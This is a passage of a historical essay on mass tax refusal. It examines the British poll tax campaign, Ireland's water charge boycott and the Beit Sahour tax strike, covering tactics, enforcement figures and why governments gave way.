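*Resistance to the Poll Tax* (Preston, 2003) collects campaigners' recollections. The first anti-poll tax union formed in Maryhill, Glasgow, in April 1987, two years before any bills went out. That November, a conference of local groups decided to concentrate on non-registration and non-payment, and to put less effort into persuading councils and their staff not to run the tax. Ealing's campaigners asked the council and its workers to refuse to run it, but neither would, and Murgatroyd concludes that non-payment became the main tactic "almost by default".

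Britain had more than a thousand anti-poll tax unions by November 1989, and the number trebled in April 1990. Danny Burns, an organiser in Bristol, recalls about 30 in the Bristol area, one with over 500 members. He thought news of the campaign spread mainly through pubs, crèches and parents gathered outside schools. Local party and trade union officials often had no idea how much was going on.

Members of Militant, a Marxist group that the Labour Party was expelling, were prominent in the national All Britain Anti-Poll Tax Federation. The federation began with a conference of 2,000 delegates, according to the Socialist Party's *Anti-Poll Tax demonstration March 1990*. The party, Militant's successor, considers the federation's part in the battle decisive. Burns disagreed with Militant's way of working, arguing that where a few activists kept control, other people left the work to them, and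 ten or fifteen such groups might have only 30 or 40 active people between them.

The unions had a tactic for each stage of collection. They first urged people not to register, because a council could bill only the people on its tax register. Nearly a million people also disappeared from the electoral roll, many of them to avoid the tax, and so lost their vote. Those who received a bill could ignore it, contest the court hearing and keep the bailiffs out.

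Much of the work was telling people what could happen to them. Ealing's leaflets explained that non-payment was not a crime and would not give anyone a criminal record. The borough's telephone advice line took at least 50 calls a week at its height. As at Bardoli, people were more willing to refuse if they knew others were refusing, so the leaflets also gave the number of people who had not paid.

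### Why Labour's leaders opposed non-payment

The Labour Party opposed the tax, but its leader, Neil Kinnock, condemned non-payment in January 1988 and later called it "a kind of dreamland". After three election defeats, Kinnock wanted Labour to look ready to govern responsibly, and the Conservatives were eager to call the party extremist. Labour also ran many of the councils that had to collect the tax. Phillip Portwood, chair of Ealing's finance sub-committee, argued that anyone who evaded the tax pushed up their neighbours' bills.

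Portwood was right about the arithmetic. A council that needs £400 from each adult has to charge £444 if it expects to lose a tenth of the money, and £500 if it expects to lose a fifth. In 1992 late payment and non-payment added an average of £28 to each bill in London. The higher bills gave Labour a moral argument against refusing to pay. They also helped the campaign by making the tax more unpopular, which could lead still more people not to pay.

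Many Labour members disagreed with their leaders. In one survey 41.9% thought the party should support people who refused to pay. At a special conference of the Scottish party in 1988, most constituency delegates voted for non-payment, and the leadership won only with the trade unions' block votes, by 512,000 to 225,000. The Scottish National Party took up non-payment instead. That November it won the Glasgow seat of Govan, where Labour's majority had been 19,509. By March 1990, 28 Labour MPs had pledged not to pay, though most soon gave way under pressure from the leadership.

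### Eleven million summonses

At the end of the tax's first year in Scotland, nearly one million of the 3.7 million people who owed it had not paid. In England and Wales, magistrates' courts issued about 11 million summonses between April 1990 and December 1991, according to Hansard (1992). They made about 8.1 million liability orders, each confirming that a person owed the tax and allowing the council to seize goods or take money from pay or benefits. Fewer than 8.1 million people received these orders, because the same person could receive one for each financial year.

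The share of the money that went unpaid was smaller than these figures suggest. Besley, Jensen and Persson, in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, compared what 346 councils in England and Wales were owed with what they collected from 1980 to 2009. On average, councils lost just under 3% before the poll tax and between 10 and 15% while it lasted. Welsh councils expected to collect 94% of the first year's charge, according to Hansard's *local government finance*. Inner London did far worse, and in Lambeth 43% of those who owed the tax had paid nothing by the end of December 1990, nine months into the year. In Ealing the figure was 21%, and eleven months later the borough was still owed £16 million of the £92 million due for that year.

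Many people who ignored the first bill paid after a threat. In November 1990 Ealing sent 71,000 reminders that mentioned court action, and £6 million came in within a week, equal to almost 14,000 full charges.

### Clogging up the courts

The campaign's best-known tactic was to attend court. Debtors had little to argue about, because magistrates could consider only whether the council had followed the correct procedure, and poverty was no defence at this stage. But contesting a case took up court time. According to one national bulletin, if 5,000 people in a town each contested their case for 20 minutes, the hearings would take 1,667 hours. At six hours a day, that is 278 days, more than the 261 weekdays in a year.

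Turning up in court to contest the summonses sometimes worked. On the Isle of Wight, one of the first places to hold hearings, a crowd attended and an activist showed that the council had sent the summonses too soon after the final reminders. The court dismissed all 1,800 summonses, according to the Socialist Party's *Defending Poll Tax Non-Payers*.

Ealing's first hearing, in October 1990, also encouraged the campaigners. The council had deliberately summonsed only 200 people. Twenty-five paid beforehand, and the court took two and a half hours to hear the dozen who came to contest their cases. At that rate, the campaigners thought, the borough would need twenty years to deal with all its non-payers.

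By late January 1991 Ealing council was summonsing 4,000 people for a single day. If 7% had come and taken twelve minutes each, as in October, their cases would have filled 56 hours. Yet the campaigners never stopped a hearing in Ealing. The court called defendants in groups of five or more. It banned "McKenzie friends", lay helpers who could sit beside a defendant and suggest questions. Ushers directed people to a room where council officials offered to arrange payment. The council had also enclosed a notice with early summonses, telling people in large red type that they did not have to attend. Most activists had jobs and could not spend every other Thursday in court.

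According to figures the All Britain Federation circulated at the end of 1991, courts spent 23,558 hours on poll tax cases and made just over 8 million orders, about one every eleven seconds. Some 196,000 people came to contest their cases, roughly one for every 41 orders. The campaign's bulletin had predicted that the courts would fail to cope if one in 37 appeared. Attendance came close to that, but magistrates did not give each person the 20 minutes that the prediction assumed.

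Statewatch's *UK* puts the cost of court time for 8 million summonses up to September 1991 at £5.1 million, or only 64p a summons. The courts slowed enforcement only as long as they heard people properly.

Their haste damaged their reputation and led to legal trouble. In January 1991 the High Court allowed magistrates to refuse McKenzie friends, but that ruling was overturned on appeal in August. In early 1992 the High Court confirmed that the computer records councils used to prove non-payment were hearsay and might be inadmissible. Courts in 40 areas adjourned nearly 250,000 summonses. The government then changed the law, and Labour complained only that it should have acted sooner.

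### Bailiffs, police and prison

A liability order brings in no money by itself, and enforcing the orders after the hearings caused further delays. By the end of 1991, there were some 8,000 orders for each of the roughly one thousand certificated bailiffs in England and Wales. Bailiffs could not force their way into a home, and the campaign publicized this with the slogan "Don't let them in and they can't win!" In Ealing the bailiffs got money in only 10 to 15% of cases. Two-thirds of the people they were looking for had moved by the first visit.

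In Scotland, sheriff officers could force entry, value a debtor's goods and later sell them. Campaigners gathered crowds outside homes to turn the officers away. Some memoirs describe whole neighbourhoods rising up, but Murgatroyd finds that experienced activists, often from other areas, usually did the organising. Ealing's campaigners tried to set up a telephone chain to call out neighbours, but failed. Residents there kept bailiffs out individually by not opening their doors.

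Councils could also ask an employer to deduct the debt from a debtor's wages, which would have turned the poll tax into something like a withheld tax. But they first had to find out where each debtor worked. Ealing had not tried wage deductions by January 1992 because officials thought they were too much work. Deductions from benefits were also slow to start, and only 58,000 people nationwide were paying arrears that way in May 1991.

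The last resort was prison, but a court first had to hold a new hearing to examine the debtor's means. In Ealing, about 80% of people summonsed to these hearings came only if the police arrested them, so the process also depended on police time. By the government's figures, a prison place cost £49 a day and a police or court cell £220. Thirty days in prison therefore cost about £1,470, more than three times Ealing's annual charge.

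The threat did work on individuals. Ealing had begun proceedings against 1,428 people by October 1992, and 90% of those who attended paid. Magistrates sent 76 people straight to prison, but only three served their full term. The others paid, had friends and relatives pay, or won early release, in at least two cases from the High Court. In the earlier formula, the council could bring c, the recovered share, close to 1 for any one debtor, but not for tens of thousands at once.

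In England and Wales, 10 people served prison sentences for not paying in 1990–91 and 704 the following year. Under the rates, the previous local tax, courts had jailed about 400 people a year. Millions were in arrears, so any one non-payer's risk of jail was very small.

### Those who would not pay and those who could not

Nobody knows how many of the non-payers were refusing in the strict sense. The courts did not record why people had not paid, and the government told Parliament that it did not know how many of them received income support, the basic benefit for the poor (Hansard, March 1991).

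Murgatroyd describes five kinds of non-payer. Some people were willing to pay but were waiting for a correct bill, after councils had lost cheques and benefit claims and billed children and the dead. Some hoped to get away with it. Others withheld payment when they saw that many people already had. A large group did not have the money, and the last group refused on political or moral grounds. Murgatroyd gives no numbers for these groups, and one person could belong to several.

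Evidence from Ealing suggests that many non-payers could not afford the tax. The woman who ran the advice line recalled that callers were very rarely refusing on principle. Most were frightened and on benefits or low wages. People who call for help are likely to be in more trouble than people who throw the bill away, so her account probably overstates the hardship among non-payers. The borough also had a backlog of about 12,000 housing and poll tax benefit claims in April 1991, so some people who appeared to be refusing were waiting for a rebate.

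Only three people in Ealing went to prison as an openly political act, and two of them had large debts. But going to prison is too strict a test of political conviction. Most of the activists refused to pay for two years, ignored three letters and a bailiff, and then paid to avoid jail.

Murgatroyd concludes that non-payment was "a mass expression of bloody mindedness" rather than a disciplined campaign. Many of these people were closer to evaders than to the farmers of Bardoli, who had signed a pledge. Although they stayed silent, their non-payment was visible because councils published the totals and newspapers printed them. Each non-payer added to a number that people took as a verdict on the tax.

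### What ended the tax

The government announced on 21 March 1991 that it would abolish the tax, less than a year after introducing it in England and Wales. Campaigners credited non-payment, while most politicians and academics credited elections and the Conservative Party's fear of losing them.

The most famous event of the campaign was the Trafalgar Square riot of 31 March 1990, the day before the tax began in England and Wales. Some 200,000 people marched through London, and fighting broke out between police and demonstrators. People still dispute who started it. The riot drew worldwide attention to the tax, but the government did not change course, and the Conservatives recovered somewhat in the polls over the following months.

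Conservative MPs' fear for their seats had a more direct effect. In April 1990 three-quarters of people in one poll thought Thatcher "extreme", and by the autumn many of her MPs were ready to replace her. She resigned in November, after a leadership contest in which the poll tax was one of several complaints. All the second-round candidates promised a fundamental review of the tax. The winner, John Major, put Michael Heseltine, a long-standing critic of it, in charge of the review. On 7 March 1991 the Conservatives lost a by-election in Ribble Valley, their thirteenth-safest seat, which they had held by 19,528 votes. In one survey there, 57% of voters named the tax as the issue most likely to affect their vote. Two weeks later the government announced that it would abolish the tax.

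Events in Scotland support this explanation. Ministers had seen nearly a million Scots fail to pay and still introduced the tax in England and Wales. The Conservatives had won only 24% of the Scottish vote in 1987 and had few seats there to lose. The government changed course only when mass non-payment coincided with a threat to its English seats.

But lost votes do not explain why the government abolished the tax instead of making it cheaper. Many Conservatives wanted to keep it with much lower bills, and the budget of 19 March cut bills sharply, which might have been enough if their size had been the whole problem. Two days later the cabinet scrapped the tax anyway. Major told his colleagues that "in the final analysis, difficulties of collection rendered [the tax] unworkable", and that most people still thought it unfair. Besley and his co-authors also cite a letter, released from government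 archives in 2017, in which Major called the tax "uncollectible".

Lower bills would have made collection less worthwhile. Someone with the maximum rebate owed about £78 on a charge of £390 but £50 on a charge of £250, while a reminder, a hearing and a bailiff's visit cost the same in both cases. The Audit Commission, which oversaw councils' finances, had already concluded that the cost of pursuing the poorest debtors was "disproportionate". It also found that wage deductions, bailiffs and the threat of prison had not produced payment in 80% of cases.

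David Butler, Andrew Adonis and Tony Travers wrote the standard history of the tax, *Failure in British Government* (1994). In a passage that Murgatroyd quotes, they judge that the organised campaign "played a fairly insignificant role" in the tax's downfall. But they think that non-payment in the inner cities "undoubtedly helped undermine" it, because a tax has to be collectable with broad consent.

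Murgatroyd replies that the two cannot be neatly separated, because people used to paying the rates would have been slower to stop if nobody had told them what the penalties were and how many others were not paying. This is plausible, and it fits the growth of non-payment in the second year. By the end of June 1991 over a third of people had paid nothing towards that year's charge, compared with under a quarter at the same stage in 1990. But the government had announced abolition in the meantime, which gave people a new reason to wait. Non-payment also continued after most of the local unions had faded away, so by then it no longer depended on them.

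Most likely, elections determined when the tax ended, and the difficulty of collecting it ruled out a cheaper version. High bills and non-payment made each other worse, so they are not really rival explanations. Of the four channels of pressure, the defection of politicians mattered most. Officials mostly stayed at their posts. Summonses still went out, even though some of Ealing's council staff leaked plans to the campaigners and some police officers privately told them that they opposed the tax too.

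### The move to VAT

To cut poll tax bills, the government had to replace the lost revenue. In the budget of 19 March 1991, the chancellor, Norman Lamont, took £140 off every bill and paid for it by raising value-added tax from 15% to 17.5%. The average charge fell from about £390 to about £250 in England and Scotland, and from about £260 to about £120 in Wales. Hansard (1991) records that the change moved about £4¼ billion from local to central taxation and left councils to raise about £7 billion. Local taxpayers had been due to pay roughly £11¼ billion, so the amount they owed fell by more than a third.

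Lamont justified the move by arguing that local taxes had become too heavy and that VAT was efficient to collect. He also called VAT fair, because much of what poorer households bought was free of it. He did not present the move as an answer to non-payment.

Whatever the intention, the change made refusal harder. Because shops collect VAT, people who had never paid the poll tax still paid the higher rate on a new washing machine, and they gained nothing from the cut in the charge. Someone who paid the charge in full saved money if they spent less than £5,600 a year, before tax, on goods and services that carried VAT, because an extra 2.5% on £5,600 equals the £140 cut. Ireland later made a similar move when it used general taxation to replace water charges that people had refused to pay.

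If councils were losing 10 to 15% of £11¼ billion, non-payers were withholding about £1.1 billion to £1.7 billion a year. The government spent at least two and a half times that amount on cutting bills, because it had to win back people who were paying as well as people who were not.

A week after the budget, the Conservative MP Ralph Howell asked Major why, if an extra 2% on VAT solved half the problem, 5% would not solve all of it. Major accepted the arithmetic, in an exchange reproduced by the John Major Archive, but he saw "important principles at stake about people contributing directly" to the cost of local services. The government could have abolished the local bill, which would have left people with no local bill to refuse to pay. It kept a smaller one so that voters would still notice what their council cost.

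### Council tax and the arrears

Council tax replaced the poll tax in April 1993 and is still in place. It is a property tax with eight value bands, a 25% discount for people living alone and, at the start, full rebates for the poorest. Each household gets one bill. This made the tax easier to collect, because councils had fewer bills to send and property does not move. Council tax also removed the small debts that had been hardest to justify pursuing. The legislation that introduced it barred councillors who had not paid their own poll tax or council tax from voting on financial matters.

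Campaigners asked for an amnesty on the old debts, but the government refused because it would be unfair to those who had paid. Labour's 1991 conference rejected an amnesty too. Ministers gave councils six years instead of two to pursue arrears. In October 1993, six months after the tax had ended, 11 million people in England and Wales still owed poll tax. By then London's councils had written off £220 million and were owed another £160 million.

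Courts also jailed more people than before. In the year to March 1994, 1,202 people served sentences for poll tax debts, and the average term rose to 32 days. Rona Epstein and Ian Wise studied 143 people who had won permission to challenge their imprisonment, of whom 56 were on income support and 19 had no income. The High Court found nearly 100 of the sentences unlawful. Most people who had refused on principle had paid long before, and those jailed after the campaign had won were mainly people who could not afford to pay.

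Non-payment outlasted the tax in another way. Councils were still losing 6.3% of what they were owed in 1993–94, more than twice the rate before the poll tax, although the new tax was much like the old rates. Besley and his co-authors explain this by shame. In their model people pay partly because they fear punishment, partly because they think it right, and partly because others will think less of them if they do not. When many people stop paying, not paying says less about anyone's character, and the shame weakens. In simplified form:

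share not paying after t years = normal share + jump × a^t

Here a is the fraction of the extra non-payment that persists from one year to the next. Suppose the normal non-payment rate is 3%, the poll tax adds 10 percentage points and a is 0.5. Once the tax ends, non-payment falls from 13% to 8% after one year and 5.5% after two. If shame played no part, a would be zero and the rate would return to 3% as soon as the tax ended.

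The councils' figures fit the gradual decline. Non-payment took longest to return to normal where it had risen most under the poll tax, and differences in how well councils enforced payment did not explain the delay.

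## Ireland's water charges, 2014 to 2017

Two decades after the poll tax, Ireland began billing households for water, and about a third of them never paid anything. The government suspended the charge a year after the first bills went out, and in 2017 parliament voted to refund everyone who had paid. Legally, the charge was a fee owed to Irish Water, a state-owned company. Campaigners called it a tax, and it worked much like one because households could not choose another supplier.

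*‘You Don’t Miss the Water ’til the Well Runs Dry’* (Clinch and Pender, 2019), a University College Dublin study, traces Ireland's earlier attempts to charge households for water. Households paid for public water through local rates until 1977, when a new government abolished the domestic rates. Later governments ran short of money and let councils charge again in the 1980s. Dubliners resisted in the mid-1990s with demonstrations, boycotts and court cases, and the government abolished the charges nationwide before the 1997 election.

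After the crash of 2008, Irish tax revenue fell with the property market, and the state took on the banks' losses. In November 2010 it accepted rescue loans from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In return it agreed, among other things, to start charging for water. Irish Water published its first tariff, which averaged €278 a household, in mid-2014, after six years of spending cuts and new taxes.

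More than 100,000 people marched in Dublin that October, five times as many as the organisers expected, according to a sympathetic account in New Left Review. Residents also stood in front of their homes to stop contractors installing meters. The main campaign, Right2Water, included Sinn Féin, socialist parties and several trade unions. Sinn Féin and the unions were reluctant to call for non-payment, while the socialists and many local groups openly called for it.

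The government responded by capping yearly bills at €160 for households with one adult and €260 for larger ones. It also offered a €100 "water conservation grant" to every household that registered, whether or not it saved any water.

### Why people could refuse this bill but not the property tax

Ireland introduced a property tax during the same crisis and, unlike the water charges, it survived. O'Leary (2018), in *How (not) to do public policy*, notes that ministers at first expected each measure to raise about €500 million a year and had no strong reason to think one would be more unpopular than the other.

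Ireland's property tax began in 2012 as a flat €100 household charge that owners paid to their councils. In some areas only 54% paid. In 2013 the government replaced the charge with the Local Property Tax and gave collection to the Revenue Commissioners, the national tax authority, and compliance rose to 95%.

The Revenue Commissioners could collect the local property tax without the owner's cooperation. The *Finance (Local Property Tax) Act 2012* (Irish Statute Book, 2012) provides for deductions from wages and welfare payments, and Revenue's consolidated text of the law also covers pensions. Revenue did not need to do this for most owners. In 2018, it was still deducting the tax from 55,000 people who had been under compulsory deduction in 2017. It also initially refused 11,300 requests for tax clearance in 2018 because of unpaid property tax, then granted almost 97% of them once the owners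 had agreed how to pay.

Irish Water had no such powers. To collect unpaid bills in 2016, it did little more than send letters and text messages and make occasional phone calls, according to The Journal's *Irish Water have finally stopped sending out bills*. It could add a small penalty for late payment, but unpaid bills mattered mainly to people selling a home, who had to show that they owed no water charges on it.

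The government could have asked the Revenue Commissioners to collect the water charge too. But it wanted to keep Irish Water's borrowing out of the national debt, so the company had to look like a business with paying customers. This plan depended on households paying, but it left the company with little means of making them pay.

### Payment bill by bill

The first bills went out in April 2015. In July, The Journal's *Revealed* reported that 675,000 of about 1.5 million households, or 43%, had paid. Campaigners could now say that 57% had not. Ministers preferred to cite the money collected, which was €30.5 million of the €66.8 million due to Irish Water, or 46%, according to the parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2015). The minister called this "an encouraging start".

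The table covers the next four bills. The customer and cash figures come from Utility Week's *Two-thirds of Irish Water customers paid bills in first year* (2016) and, for the last bill, Newstalk's *Irish Water* (2016). From the second bill on, the share of money due that was paid comes from a Sinn Féin councillor in the Galway Advertiser. These shares match the cash figures if about €68 million was due each quarter.

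| Water used in | Customers who had paid anything so far | Money received | Share of money due |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2015 | 44% | €30.5m | 46% |
| April–June 2015 | 55% | €38.0m | 56% |
| July–September 2015 | 61% | €42.3m | 62% |
| October–December 2015 | 64% | €33.4m | 49% |
| January–March 2016 | 65% | €18.3m | 27% |

The rival figures are compatible. The 57% was an early count, and many people paid late. By September, 775,000 households had paid something, according to MyHome.ie's *Irish Water claims 51% of people have now paid their bills* (2015). The 64% includes everyone who had paid all or part of any bill for 2015. A family that paid once in May and never again is still included, so the percentage could keep rising while revenue fell.

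Oireachtas (2016) records that 64% of customers paid something towards the year's charges, but their payments came to only 53% of the amount billed, €144.2 million out of €271 million. The share of money collected was lower because those customers paid an average of €148, or 83% of the average bill of €178.

Payment was improving until the general election of 26 February 2016 approached. The fourth bills went out in January and February, while parties were arguing over whether to keep the charge. During the talks after the election, about 4% of customers who paid by direct debit moved to cancel, The Journal reported, and payments of every kind fell in March. The fifth bills arrived in April and May, as the parties agreed to suspend the charge, and brought in just over a quarter of what was due. People had little reason to pay a bill that politicians were about to withdraw. The collapse in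 payment therefore resulted mostly from the political retreat and cannot have been its main cause.

### Whom the protesters spoke for

Clinch and Pender give five reasons why the charge failed. Many people considered water a human right that general taxation should pay for. Few trusted the government after the crash. Many feared that billing would lead to privatisation. Ministers talked about costs and revenue while campaigners talked about fairness. Finally, the bills came at the end of a long run of tax rises, just as the government was announcing that the economy had recovered, so people may have felt they could refuse without putting the country at risk. New Left Review, which is far friendlier to the protesters, makes the same point about the talk of recovery.

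Clinch and Pender also argue that the protesters spoke for a minority, at most about 30% of households. They exclude the 48.5% of households that had paid Irish Water something and the 20% that already paid for a private well or a local group scheme. In a September 2015 poll, 80% of voters said they would eventually pay, up from 48% the year before. In the 2016 exit poll, only 8% named water charges as the main influence on their vote.

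The 30% figure understates opposition to the charge and overstates refusal to pay it. People with their own wells had no Irish Water bill to refuse, so it is unknown how many of them would have refused one. Some customers paid while objecting to the charge, as Clinch and Pender accept. Among households that did receive bills, 36%, or about 545,000, had paid nothing for 2015, but some of them could not afford to pay. *You don't miss the water 'til the well runs dry* (Clinch and Pender, 2018), a longer version of the study, quotes protesters who said they were already going short of food.

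Public opinion was also unsettled. In a March 2017 poll, just over half of respondents agreed that there should be no charge for water however much people used, but 70% agreed that everyone should pay something.

A minority this large could still frighten politicians. At a by-election in Dublin South West in October 2014, Sinn Féin and the Socialist Party together won 57.5% of the vote, while the two governing parties' combined share fell from 64% to just over 17%. Clinch and Pender think fear of losing seats helped make the government retreat, although the exit poll suggests that politicians overestimated the danger.

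### From the Eurostat ruling to the refunds

The government's financial plan failed before the government lost its majority. According to *Fiscal Space, Irish Water and Water Charges* (McDonnell, 2016), keeping Irish Water out of the public accounts would have improved the budget balance by close to €500 million a year, making room for other spending. Because EU rules limited Ireland's deficit, this was worth more to ministers than the charge itself.

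Under EU accounting rules, a state-owned company normally counts as a business only if its sales cover at least half of its production costs. Irish statisticians calculated that Irish Water's sales covered 54%. In July 2015, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure at 48% and ruled that the company was part of government (*Sector classification of Irish Water*, 2015). The figures differed because Eurostat would not count as sales the €60 million that the state was going to pay the company for children's free water.

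Eurostat mentioned that households had paid less than half of the first bill, but non-payment did not decide the result, because the 48% figure was calculated as if every customer paid in full. Allowing for expected non-payment would have reduced it to 43%, and also deducting the €100 grants, to 30%.

The caps on bills did more damage to the plan than unpaid bills did. The government was giving Irish Water €129 million in 2015 to make up for the caps. If households had paid that sum, sales would have covered about 60% of costs, although Eurostat also doubted that a company so closely controlled by ministers was independent. Clinch and Pender treat the caps as a response to the protests, while Eurostat reports that the government dropped uncapped bills because they would have varied too much between households. If the protests were the main reason, the marches of 2014 hurt the plan more than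 the unpaid bills of 2015 did.

After the 2016 election, Fine Gael, the larger governing party, needed the support of its old rival, Fianna Fáil, to stay in power. Fianna Fáil insisted on ending the charges. Their agreement of 3 May suspended billing for nine months while an expert commission reviewed the charges. The Wexford Echo (2016) reported that the treasury would make up whatever Irish Water lost. The European Commission objected that charging was now "established practice" in Ireland.

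In April 2017 a parliamentary committee was preparing to recommend that general taxation fund normal household water use and that households be penalised for wasting water. The Journal's *Paid your water bills?* reported that the committee's draft also proposed compensating those who had paid. An act passed later that year refunded all domestic charges paid since January 2015, according to legalblog.ie's *Water Charges Removed*.

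Irish Water had collected about €162 million through the five bills. It refunded the money, so the state kept no revenue from the charge, just as if every household had refused to pay. Clinch and Pender suggest the government may have feared that, without refunds, people who had lost money by obeying the law might refuse to pay the next charge.

### The rise of corporation tax

While households were disputing water bills of €260, corporation tax receipts were growing by far more than households could withhold. Receipts rose from about €4.5 billion in 2014 to more than €6 billion in 2015 and about €8 billion in 2017, and their share of tax revenue rose from 11% to 16%. The increase in 2015 alone was about six times what Irish Water was billing all its household customers. Much of the corporation tax came from a small number of foreign multinationals.

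Corporation tax has continued to grow. O'Donoghue (2025), in *Government collects €10 billion in corporation tax in November*, expected it to raise about €32 billion in 2025, which would be some 30% of the €105.7 billion in total tax that KPMG reports for the year. Grant Thornton reports that corporation tax was triple its 2019 level and attributes the increase to the profits of multinational drug and technology companies.

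The ten largest payers contribute 57% of Ireland's corporation tax, according to a finance department paper that RTÉ reported in December 2025. That is about €18 billion of a €32 billion total, or 17% of all Irish tax. If those ten companies owed 1.5% less, the state would lose as much as it had hoped to collect from household water charges in 2015. Some Virginia counties now depend similarly on data centres.

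In a Government of Ireland statement in autumn 2025, the finance minister, Paschal Donohoe, called corporation tax "a highly volatile revenue stream" and said the state had put about €16 billion of windfall receipts into savings funds. Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Offshoring Risks to Corporate Tax Receipts* (2025) reported that the finance department warned in December against basing permanent spending on this money.

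### Did the state need the payers?

One explanation of the campaign's success is that the state needed households to pay and could not make them. When ministers designed the charge, the state needed the money because the country was relying on rescue loans and the plan for Irish Water depended on sales to customers. The property tax also supports this explanation. In the same crisis, the same government gave up the water charge but kept the property tax, which, unlike the charge, it could deduct from wages.

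But households left only about €127 million unpaid for 2015, or 0.3% of the state's tax revenue, about the same share as Bardoli's farmers withheld from Bombay in 1928. The state also kept little of the €144 million that households did pay. About €89 million went on conservation grants, some of it to people who were not Irish Water customers, and running the grant scheme cost another €6 million. That left about €49 million, before the cost of meters and billing. After Eurostat's ruling, the state could no longer use the charge to get around the deficit rules either. By 2016 it had much less need for households to pay than in 2010.

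The other explanation is that the government gave way because it could afford to. A government with plenty of other income loses little by dropping one unpopular tax, and may prefer that to a long fight with voters. Ireland's history fits this fairly well. Governments introduced water charges when money was short, in the 1980s and after 2010, and dropped them when the economy was growing, in 1997 and 2016.

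There is also evidence against this explanation. McDonnell estimated in March 2016 that the government had only €2.5 billion to €4.5 billion for real increases in spending over the next five years, so money still looked tight to the people negotiating that spring, who could not have known that the jump in corporation tax would last. In 1977 the government had used borrowed money to abolish the rates. And during the boom of the early 2000s, Dublin's councils kept their charges for rubbish collection despite a campaign against them. Courts jailed several activists, and a year after the campaign's height some areas reported that everyone was paying.

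The most likely explanation combines the two. Non-payment kept the dispute alive until an election gave Fianna Fáil the power to end it, and the state's growing income made the concession affordable. If so, the campaign's success is little evidence of what refusal could win on a larger question, because cancelling the charge cost the government very little and did not require it to change anything else it was doing. The movement gained little further political momentum from its victory, according to Accounting and Business (2019).

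Cabinet and finance department papers from late 2014 to May 2016 could help to show whether the government retreated in 2016 because of the refusal itself or because it had money to spare. If officials were warning that Irish Water could not operate without the missing payments, the state needed the payers. If they were telling ministers that rising tax receipts would cover the loss, it could afford to do without them. A fall in corporation tax receipts would allow a harder test. If a future government short of money brought back water charges and held out against a refusal as large as that of 2015, spare money would look like the main reason for the 2016 retreat. If it gave way again, the refusal itself would look more important.

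## Beit Sahour, 1988 to 1989

Beit Sahour is a town just east of Bethlehem in the West Bank, which Israel captured from Jordan in 1967 and governed through army commanders. Its residents had no vote in the state that taxed them, whereas people who refused to pay the Irish water charge could also vote against the politicians who had introduced it. In December 1987 Palestinians in the West Bank and the Gaza Strip began an uprising, the first intifada, and the merchants of Beit Sahour stopped paying their taxes.

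About 12,000 people lived in the town. Most were Christians, though MERIP's *Religion and Political Identity in Bayt Sahour* (1990) gives estimates of the Muslim share as high as 30%. According to CNEWA's *The Star in the East*, the town had the highest proportion of university graduates in the West Bank. Its businesses included sewing and carpentry workshops, grocers, pharmacies and dealers in building materials. A handful of extended families dominated local politics, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tax Revolt Galvanizes Struggle* cites this as a main reason the town stayed united.

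### Handing in the identity cards

Few people in the West Bank had paid much income tax before the uprising. In *The system of taxation in the West Bank and Gaza Strip*, a report for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, Lazar (1990) describes collection as mostly bargaining, because few traders kept books. Israel had extended its value-added tax to the territories in 1976 and had tried to enforce it more firmly since 1981.

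Merchants paid these taxes themselves, so they could withhold them. Palestinians who worked in Israel could not, because their employers deducted income tax and social security from their wages.

The merchants gave their reasons to Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group whose findings appear in the International Commission of Jurists' *West Bank* (1988). They complained that nobody accounted for their tax money and that they got no services in return. They also objected that Israel had introduced VAT after the occupation began. Their slogan was "no taxation without representation".

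In July 1988 officials tried to collect the arrears by force, and 500 residents handed in their identity cards. Palestinians had to carry these cards, and soldiers at roadblocks stopped or arrested anyone without one. Officials had been confiscating cards from people who owed tax and returning them on payment. By giving up their cards, the residents removed this means of pressure, but they could no longer travel safely. On 7 July the army imposed a curfew on the town and lifted it for only two hours over the next eight days.

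The authorities later offered to halve the tax debts, but the town still refused to pay. It is unclear how much of this refusal was voluntary. Emil Salameh, who owned a sewing workshop, told B'Tselem that someone had burned his car because they suspected he had paid for a vehicle licence. An Israeli reservist described a plumbing merchant who asked a tax squad to take all his stock even if he paid, because he expected others to destroy whatever was left. Another merchant asked the soldiers to arrest him so that nobody would know he had paid. The army blamed local committees linked to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a radical faction.

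Some merchants therefore withheld their taxes out of fear, as some farmers had at Bardoli, where the usual penalty was a boycott rather than arson. But fear does not explain why 500 people gave up their identity cards, or why Issa Hir, a 55-year-old diabetic who sold building supplies, refused to negotiate with the authorities and stayed in prison without seeking bail.

### From permits to siege

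In December 1988 the army commander in the West Bank issued Order 1262, which let officials deny anyone who owed tax 23 kinds of licence and service, including driving licences, building permits and permission to travel abroad. An applicant had to collect stamps from seven authorities, including both tax offices.

Arrests followed in the summer of 1989. Soldiers took Salameh from his home during a curfew in early July and held him for several days in a small room in Bethlehem with 60 or 70 other people.

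On 20 September the army began a much larger operation. It closed the town to outsiders, cut the telephone lines and imposed a curfew from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. Each night squads took 20 or 30 people from their homes, and the next morning made them open their shops for officials to search. The army distributed a leaflet warning residents that once the press lost interest, "you alone will go hungry and pay the price of refusal". It lifted the siege on 31 October.

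Officials took far more than some merchants appear to have owed. Farid el Tawil, who sold paint and building materials, had paid NIS 3,000 (new Israeli shekels) a year in income tax before the uprising and estimated that he owed about NIS 6,000 in arrears. The VAT office said he owed another NIS 22,000. By his estimate, officials seized goods worth NIS 152,000. Lazar reports that seized goods sold at auction for 40 to 50% of their shop price, so officials had to take goods worth at least twice a debt to recover it. Even at those prices, Tawil's goods would have raised more than twice both debts combined.

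Estimates of the total seized depend on who made them and what they counted:

- JTA's *IDF Lifts Siege on Beit Sahur Saying It Quashed Tax Revolt* gives more than $1 million, including bank accounts and 33 vehicles.
- Lazar estimates at least NIS 3 million, about $1.5 million at the time, without the bank accounts and vehicles.
- Kuwait's ambassador to the UN cited Israeli newspapers for a figure of about $2 million.
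- Against the Current (1990), a socialist magazine that supported the residents, gives more than $3 million.

Sources also differ on the number of arrests. JTA reports that the army arrested 40 merchants, while Lazar counts more than 60, of whom 35 remained in detention awaiting trial. Against the Current puts total arrests at close to 350.

According to JTA, Israel's defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, saw the refusal as a test of strength against the leaders of the uprising and promised to continue the measures for as long as it lasted. Against the Current reports that he wanted to make the town "an example".

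### The right to tax an occupied town

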